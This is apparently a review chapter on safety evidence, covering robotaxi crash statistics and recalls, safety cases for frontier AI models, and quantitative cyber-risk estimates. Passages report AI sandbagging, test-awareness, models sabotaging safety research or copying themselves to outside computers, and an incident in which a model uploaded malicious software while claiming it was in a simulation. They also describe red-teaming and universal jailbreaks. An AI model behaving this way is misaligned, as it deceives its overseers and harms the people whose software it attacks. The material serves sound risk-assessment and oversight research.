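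The human benchmark varies far more than Waymo's crash rate. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, against human benchmarks of 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at only 1.27, about a fifth of Waymo's figure. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and found that Waymo's overall crash rate there was 35 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, but the 90 per cent reduction depends on the choice of benchmark as well as on the car.

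Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to match. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the estimated reduction in such crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Teoh and colleagues instead read the company's crash descriptions and discarded the 78 per cent that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported.

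About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at driverless crashes from all American operators and found that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in how often crashes injured someone. That gap concerns the severity of crashes, so empty cars cannot explain why there are fewer crashes. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

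Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles, so one version driving that far without any would be very little proof of its safety. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes of any kind over the same distance, enough to reveal a large deterioration but not a rare fault. The pooled record is therefore weaker evidence about the latest version.

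Finally, the average human driver is a modest standard. Comparing Waymo only with newer cars makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Sober, attentive drivers would be a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in such crashes would become 64 per cent.

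None of these corrections removes the advantage on injuries, but outsiders still depend on the operators, who write the crash reports and redact parts of them. Jang had a language model read the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these because it tended to follow the operator's account. Other companies publish few mileage figures or none, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

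### Near misses, hard braking and simulated crashes

Surrogate safety measures count events that are more frequent than injuries and may predict crashes, so that developers can find problems before anyone is hurt. One measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Analysts might count a near miss whenever the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, or count how often the car brakes hard.

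Some evidence suggests that near crashes can stand in for crashes in studies of human drivers. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, used recordings from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors, which captured 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. The two were strongly related, though analyses based on near crashes tended to understate how much a given factor raised the risk.

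The relationship between surrogate events and crashes may be different for driverless cars than for human drivers. A driverless car might brake hard because it detected a child sooner than a person would have, or because it misclassified a shadow as a child. Some dangerous behaviour also produces no surrogate event. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus doesn't brake hard, and has no near miss unless a child steps out.

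Simulating crashes avoids the wait. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crash people have, but the method cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

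Engineers look for those by simulating ordinary traffic and waiting for something to go wrong. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 such tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 0.00416 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything, so even this high rate excludes crashes caused by sensor errors. A stronger check would compare the estimate with Autoware's record on real roads. He, Fan and colleagues warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) that simulation can underestimate risk because the simulated car and traffic never quite match the real ones.

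### The Cruise collision

In late September 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, announced that its cars had been in 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

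Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it was an unsafe control action of the kind STPA is used to find, based on an incorrect estimate of the pedestrian's position. One more crash would barely have changed Cruise's average, and in a simple count it would have appeared as one collision that another driver started.

Cruise then left the dragging out of its first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars, later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

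The omission matters for every number in this field because federal crash data consist of what operators choose to write down. With a safety case that included Aurora's fifth claim, that the company is trustworthy, a reviewer could at least have recorded doubt about that claim.

### One fault in every car

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

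All 3,067 cars had the fault. Monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The police had issued 12 citations by then. There were no collisions, so the fault did not appear in any crash rate.

The correction did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. An outside audit had found that Waymo's remote assistance followed good industry practice. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened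 an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin that morning, so Waymo's cars may be no worse than people at this. But each driver made a separate mistake, whereas a software update can introduce the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight.

The same pattern appeared on freeways. Waymo had already recalled its cars once for driving past closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Three of them later entered a single closure near Burlingame. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt at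 the closure, and Waymo restricted its freeway driving elsewhere while it reviewed its performance. Later that month it issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### What the law requires

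Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company could not meet it just by showing that its vehicles crash less often than a population that includes drunk drivers. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

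The United Nations has a regulation for automated lane keeping, and its vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader one for automated driving systems. The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system and a safety case. Authorities would audit both and test the vehicle on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer would also have to monitor the vehicle in service and report problems. Countries that apply such regulations approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it.

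The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, none of which sets a minimum for how well an automated system must drive, and NHTSA can force a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Federal law does not require a safety case, though a 2026 House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, proposed requiring one. NHTSA has required crash reports from operators since 2021. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for these reports, bringing it closer to the level at which drivers report crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because it makes comparison with human drivers easier, but it also excludes minor collisions that might have given early warning. They also want NHTSA to require mileage figures, which operators still do not have to publish.

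Because states control who may drive on their roads, California could bar Waymo from its freeways more than a week before the company announced the recall for closed lanes.

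## How are safety cases written for general-purpose AI models?

A general-purpose AI model performs many kinds of tasks for millions of people, so its developer cannot limit the safety argument to a single setting, such as one warehouse or one type of landing. Safety cases for the most capable of these models, called frontier models, focus on a few very large harms, such as helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

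### Four kinds of argument

By early 2024, researchers were calling on AI developers to show that their models were safe, but few had explained what evidence would be enough. In *Safety Cases*, published that March, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues cited a proposed California bill that asked for a "positive safety determination" but left the evidence vague. They proposed borrowing safety cases from other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and four colleagues, explained how these would fit with the safety frameworks that companies already had. A safety case can show how one system complies with its developer's framework, which is a company-wide policy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began researching safety cases the same year. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

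*Safety Cases* describes four kinds of argument:

| Argument | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without safeguards | It fails tests that stand in for the harmful task |
| Control | The model could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards | Skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will not | It behaves as intended in a wide range of tests |
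| Deference | AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are at least as reliable as human experts |

Control arguments can also cover limits on what a model does by itself, in case it acts harmfully without a user asking it to. Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to move down the list as models became more capable.

It is hard to show by testing that a model is trustworthy. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 request in 10 million. A test of a million requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing this, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million requests daily. The model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

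### Arguing that a model cannot hack

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. It might look like this for a hypothetical model, with invented scores:

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model poses no unacceptable hacking risk | Separate arguments about familiar and novel attacks |
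| Risk model | It cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Expert analysis of who might attack what, and how |
| Proxy tasks | It cannot raise non-experts to apprentice level on two sets of exercises | Expert opinion, and trials with people of known skill |
| Test results | Non-experts with the model solve 9 of 50 exercises; apprentices without it solve 20 | Scores and an independent review |
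| Elicitation | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they used |

The exercises are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player must find a piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. They are easy to mark because the player either finds the text or does not. One set tests the ability to find weaknesses in software, and the other tests the ability to exploit them.

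Developers cannot test every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the easiest attacks. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This argument is less convincing for skilled attackers, who might need help with only one difficult step.

Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer instead promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm might come too fast for the developer to respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it.

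### How the argument can fail

The exercises may not resemble the real threat. An attack on a power grid combines many skills over weeks, and adding up scores on separate puzzles may not show how well someone would carry out such an attack. Volunteers in a trial also lack a criminal's motivation. Testers under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues recommend having outsiders check the choice.

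Weak elicitation is another danger. Attackers may give the model better instructions, connect it to hacking tools or train it further. They can also simply try more often. If the model solves an exercise in 1 of 20 attempts, an attacker who runs it 100 times has a

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. Goemans and colleagues want testers facing the most sophisticated threats to keep improving their methods until further work brings little gain. They also suggest setting the permitted score low enough to leave a margin for methods the testers do not know about.

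A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this. Their main safeguard was to train the model on examples of successful hacking, because hiding an ability is hard when training rewards its use. This can fail if the examples don't suit the way the model works.

By February 2026, addressing this problem was a standard part of the argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a claim that the model cannot undermine its own assessment, with a section on whether it recognises when it is being tested.

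A model can also treat a real situation as a test. In an incident that Anthropic later analysed, its model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to the public store from which most Python programs are installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of why it misbehaved.

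### Are inability arguments still open?

Developers can no longer argue in a safety case that the strongest models of 2026 are incapable of dangerous hacking. When Anthropic released its most capable model in June 2026, it split the release in two because of the model's abilities. The general public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with those safeguards lifted. Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms. If the company could have shown that the model was incapable of dangerous hacking, it would not have needed to block such requests.

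Inability arguments still work for weaker models and for some other claims, such as that Opus 4.6 could not undermine its assessment. These claims need regular retesting because each new model may be more capable.

### Linking safeguards to real-world risk

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep people from using that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the efforts of a red team, people hired to get past the safeguards.

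Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. The red team then tries to get answers, and the developer records how long each person takes. The developer adds time for account bans, based on a separate team's measurement of how hard it is to open a new account. The result is a curve showing how much extra time an attacker needs to get a given number of answers.

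To see how this affects risk, suppose that ten novices a year attempt an attack that requires 100 answers. With an unprotected model they get two a day and finish in 50 days. One in five would persist that long, and 1 in 20 of those would succeed, so the expected number of successful attacks is

10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year.

Now suppose that the red team needed an extra day for each answer. The novices would need 150 days, and perhaps only 1 in 25 would persist. The figure falls to

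10 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year.

If 0.01 attacks a year would succeed without any AI, the safeguards reduce the model's contribution from 0.09 to 0.01. All these numbers are invented. Clymer and colleagues use curves instead of single values, and multiply the number of successful attacks by the damage each would do.

The safeguards may stop working after release, when far more people are looking for ways around them. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request answered, would return the risk in the example to 0.1 attacks a year. So the developer keeps the red team working and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to exceed the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because each attempt took so long. The promise gives much less protection if an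 attacker needs only a few answers and can act within days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave unsolved.

The link between red-team hours and real attacks is the weakest part of the argument. Clymer and colleagues assume that red-team members are more competent on average than novices and have at least the same resources, which a developer can arrange by hiring and paying them well. But they offer only expert judgement as evidence that the requests are representative and that the estimates of persistence and success are cautious. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that although red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, relating this to overall risk needs more research.

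### What companies publish

Companies now publish safety frameworks, system cards and, in some cases, risk reports. A system card describes the tests on a new model. A risk report comes closest to a safety case, because in it the company argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot risk report for Anthropic, which published it with an internal review and an independent one by the research organisation METR. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and then published its first full risk report under it. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has rules on what the reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them.

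The conclusions have become less reassuring. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions as very low but not negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted mistakes in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models. In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent hacking incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

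The August report has the main parts of a safety case for this risk:

| Part | In the August 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, is low |
| Argument | There are eight main routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers; severe misalignment is unlikely, and Anthropic would probably notice and stop most harmful attempts |
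| Evidence | Assessments of these and earlier models, monitoring, and experiments with models that researchers deliberately misaligned |
| Doubts | Sandbagging is hard to detect, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a hacking incident involving Mythos 5 |

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably cannot hide dangerous behaviour from Anthropic's checks. If that is wrong, the absence of observed misalignment is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model could produce the same clean record as a safe one. As with the warehouse robot's hazard log, nobody can prove that the list of eight routes is complete. Hacking by users has no chapter or rating of its own, even though hacking incidents helped raise the rating for misalignment.

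The report was also a month old when it came out, as it covers events only up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a long delay at the current pace of development.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more will not fix this, because some details have to stay confidential and companies should not be "checking their own homework". They propose giving independent auditors access to confidential information, and they define four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit.

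### The objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues think this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt the practices that accompany safety cases in those industries.

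Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases are written after the model is finished, to justify releasing it. Such cases rely on testers having found nothing wrong, when they should show that the developers made careful decisions throughout. Before training, for example, a company could remove some weapons-related material from the data, or decide against a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

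A safety case written only for release can also leave out a model that never reaches the public. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. The August risk report covers Model 2, so it improves on a case that starts with the decision to release.

Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards thin and inconsistent. *Safety Cases* defines a catastrophe by its size, such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it can do that much harm. In ordinary safety engineering, the wrong goal would itself be the hazard, and its possible consequences would determine how much work to put into controlling it.

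Their third objection is that some claims have evidence but no argument. In the hacking template, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on plans for monitoring and emergency response. The missing step is a claim that an attack would develop slowly enough for the developer to notice and stop it. Goemans and colleagues list the speed of attacks as a doubt, but if they had written this step as a claim, the developer would have had to find evidence for it.

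The objection about timing is largely fair, but AI developers cannot fully copy other industries here. A boiler maker knows before starting work that gas can explode, whereas an AI developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it. The developer can still decide in advance what to test during training and which results would make it stop.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case with separate goals for development, release and the period afterwards. In one example, a developer cannot remove everything about weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safeguards, and records the remaining risk for someone with the authority to accept it. The sketch shows how to organise such a case, but its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it does not establish that any particular model is safe.

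### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to writing safety cases because he thinks it makes researchers look for reasons why a model is safe, when they should be collecting evidence about how dangerous it is. Leveson makes a similar objection about confirmation bias. Greenblatt also doubts that companies racing competitors would stop if they could not make a convincing case.

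Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does consist largely of collecting evidence about risk. Goemans and colleagues argue more modestly that developers already rely on test results to decide that a model is safe to release, and that writing out the argument shows other people where to disagree with it.

*Safety Cases* has the most direct remedy for bias. It recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" against the model, and that regulators weigh the safety case and the risk case "on trial". Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases after the Nimrod accident, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But the ministry objected to the name, and it never tried having a second team argue the opposite side. The proposal is worth testing, though the opposing experts would need the kind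 of access that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors. It does not resolve Greenblatt's doubt about competition, because a company that is free to ignore its own safety case can also ignore a risk case.

### The BIG argument and reusable templates

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York propose a broader structure, in which the argument is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects the technical argument with the social setting, and a grounded one uses established practices such as hazard analysis.

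One objection to judging a model by its abilities alone is that harm can also depend on who uses it. A common example of a dangerous ability is helping a non-expert develop a biological weapon. That harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the means to act on the model's answers, so some ways to prevent it lie outside the model.

The BIG argument links four smaller arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system, single-purpose models and general-purpose models. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records. The model's developer could supply the argument about the model, including tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests would not show whether a summary might leave out an allergy, so the hospital would need a system argument about how doctors check the summaries. The ethics argument might cover whether the summaries are worse for patients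 whose records are in another language.

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published reusable templates for the individual steps. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and combine them into four patterns for common problems with AI. The patterns cover abilities that developers discover only through testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk limit.

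One of their examples is a system that helps a government assess bids for contracts. When nobody can say for certain which bid is best, a developer can argue that the system is no worse than the existing process. This is practical, but Lee and colleagues warn that nobody may ever have formally shown that the existing process was good enough.

Many organisations use another company's model, which that company can update without telling them. If this happened to the hospital, its safety case might describe a model it no longer uses. The pattern for changing models deals with this problem.

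## Can the risks of general-purpose AI be given as numbers?

Anthropic's risk reports rate the danger from its models in words such as "very low" and "low", whereas reactor and aircraft regulators ask for numbers. Researchers have begun to calculate numbers for AI too, mostly for cyberattacks, but the results are still very uncertain. In one published estimate of the yearly damage from a type of ransomware attack, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

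### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

AI companies mostly measure what a model can do, for example by counting how many hacking exercises it solves. Touzet and colleagues treat such a score as an input to a risk model, not its output. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of the exercises. The harm from its use would fall if software makers fixed the weaknesses that attackers were using, and rise if ten times as many criminals got hold of the model, but the score would stay at 80 per cent in both cases.

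To get from the score to the harm, an analyst has to add who would attack, how often they would try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply these four factors. One of their scenarios concerns criminal groups of about ten people who encrypt a small company's files and threaten to publish its data unless it pays. For a world in which AI gives no useful help, they estimate the loss at

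10 groups × 200 attacks each × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 0.064 is the chance that an attack succeeds, and is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The attackers must get into the network, run their software, gain an administrator's rights, find and copy the data, and so on. Each step is fairly likely to succeed, with a 60 per cent chance of getting in, for instance, but the attackers must complete them all. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If AI made each of nine steps 5 per cent more likely to succeed (say, 63 per cent instead of 60), the chance of completing all nine would rise by 55 per cent.

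Murray and colleagues could partly check this baseline against recorded ransom payments. If each of the roughly 3,000 people they assume to be in this trade earned what the model implies, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million.

Now suppose that AI helps these groups a little with everything. The right-hand column is invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
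|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 9% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected loss per year | $102 million | $304 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the loss triples.

These are all rough guesses, so this estimate assumes that each factor has a 90 per cent chance of being between a third of and three times its stated value. If the errors are independent and follow a log-normal distribution (a common choice for quantities that may be wrong by a multiple), the loss with AI has a 90 per cent chance of being between $34 million and $2.7 billion. The chance that it exceeds $1 billion is about 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without AI.

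The range without AI, $11 million to $920 million, overlaps heavily with the range with AI. But some errors change both totals by the same factor. If there are 20 groups to begin with instead of 10, both totals double and the increase is still threefold. An analyst may therefore be able to estimate the increase more accurately than either total.

### Six steps from scenario to estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to produce such estimates with real evidence:

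1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible cyberattacks, so analysts keep a few that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate. For cyberattacks, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI from incident records and case studies, and have a specialist review it.
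4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve a given task but nothing harder.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation into a range for the total.

Murray and colleagues tested whether the review in the third step works by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three. The test was sensible, but it involved only one reviewer.

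The fifth step depends most on judgement. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce the usual tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

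Expert time was the limiting factor, as the ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five fictional security specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, with these results for the yearly loss:

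| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves even the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row cannot be compared with the $102 million baseline to judge AI's effect, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the table comes from sampling lopsided ranges. When Murray and colleagues compared averages calculated in the same way, the models of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more costly attacks in others.

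The human experts expected much larger increases in the ransomware scenario than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6 per cent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and multiplying the estimates together widened the gap. The figures in the table may therefore be too low.

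Two of the results also look doubtful. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from the AI of October 2025, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate is based on how well AI solves hacking tasks. The expected harm from state espionage fell because the simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would slow skilled spies down, and because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

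A Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 soon cast doubt on that reasoning. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the campaign, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The spies evidently found the tools useful, though one campaign does not show that total harm rose.

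Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could point to the ones they think are wrong.

### Estimating whether a threshold is crossed

A regulator may care less about the expected loss than about whether the risk has passed an agreed limit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this purpose. In their networks, the final node is the limit, and the other nodes represent the factors that affect it, including defences. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but mainly to add up the damage from each scenario.

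For example, suppose the limit is $1 billion a year in extra losses from AI-assisted phishing, and that the main uncertainty is whether a model can run a whole scam without human help. Experts put the chance of that at 20 per cent. If it can, they think the losses have a 50 per cent chance of passing the limit, and otherwise 5 per cent. The overall chance is

(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.14.

If a test then gives a result that is four times as likely when the model has the ability as when it does not, the chance that it has the ability rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and the chance of passing the limit rises from 14 to about 28 per cent. Investigators can also use the network to reason from an outcome to its likely causes and decide where to look first. If losses had passed the limit before anyone ran the test, the chance that the model had the ability would be 0.10/0.14, or 71 per cent.

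This is a good way to update an estimate when evidence arrives, but the network cannot contain loops. Scammers change their methods to get past filters, and filter makers respond, so to model this loop an analyst has to redraw the network or add a separate copy for each period. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also do not propose a limit, since society has to decide how much risk is intolerable and statistics cannot settle the question.

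### Risk in broad bands

According to a September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop of 22 experts, the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) works through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Analysts trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from the harms to the system, rather than beginning with a few chosen attacks. This should make it harder to overlook a type of harm, though it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

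The likelihood of a scenario is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it does, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented values, this might be

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. The analyst does not report that number. According to Murray and colleagues, the method places likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude and combines them into one of ten risk levels.

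Bands reflect the uncertainty better than decimals when nobody knows whether the middle term is 0.02 or 0.05, but they hide moderate changes. If a band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a safeguard that cuts the risk from 8 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 halves the expected harm but does not change the band.

### Where the estimates are weakest

All three approaches can miss dangers that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, and their method cannot handle an entirely new kind. Workshop participants saw many current estimates as lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound of $2 billion shows that losses exceed a limit of $1 billion. But a developer seeking to release a model has to show that losses stay below the limit, and a lower bound of $200 million does not show that.

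Other omissions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full use of the model, with no working safeguards, and that defenders did not improve. They chose these assumptions because people still managed to get past safeguards and attackers tend to adopt new tools first. But with errors in both directions, it is unclear whether the totals are too high or too low.

Correlation between the inputs is harder to fix. Most analysts treat the factors as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI that writes better malicious code will probably also hide it better. In the invented example, four independent errors gave a range from $34 million to $2.7 billion. If all four factors were too high or too low together, the range would run from about $4 million to $25 billion, and the chance of exceeding $1 billion would rise from 19 to 33 per cent. A model with five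 factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Estimating each relationship would add another uncertain number, so the workshop report recommends keeping the number of factors small.

Nobody knows how well calibrated the experts are. If someone gives 50 ranges with 80 per cent confidence, about 40 should contain the true value, but there are no true values here to check them against. Murray and colleagues instead checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80, so some experts did this and others hardly at all. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

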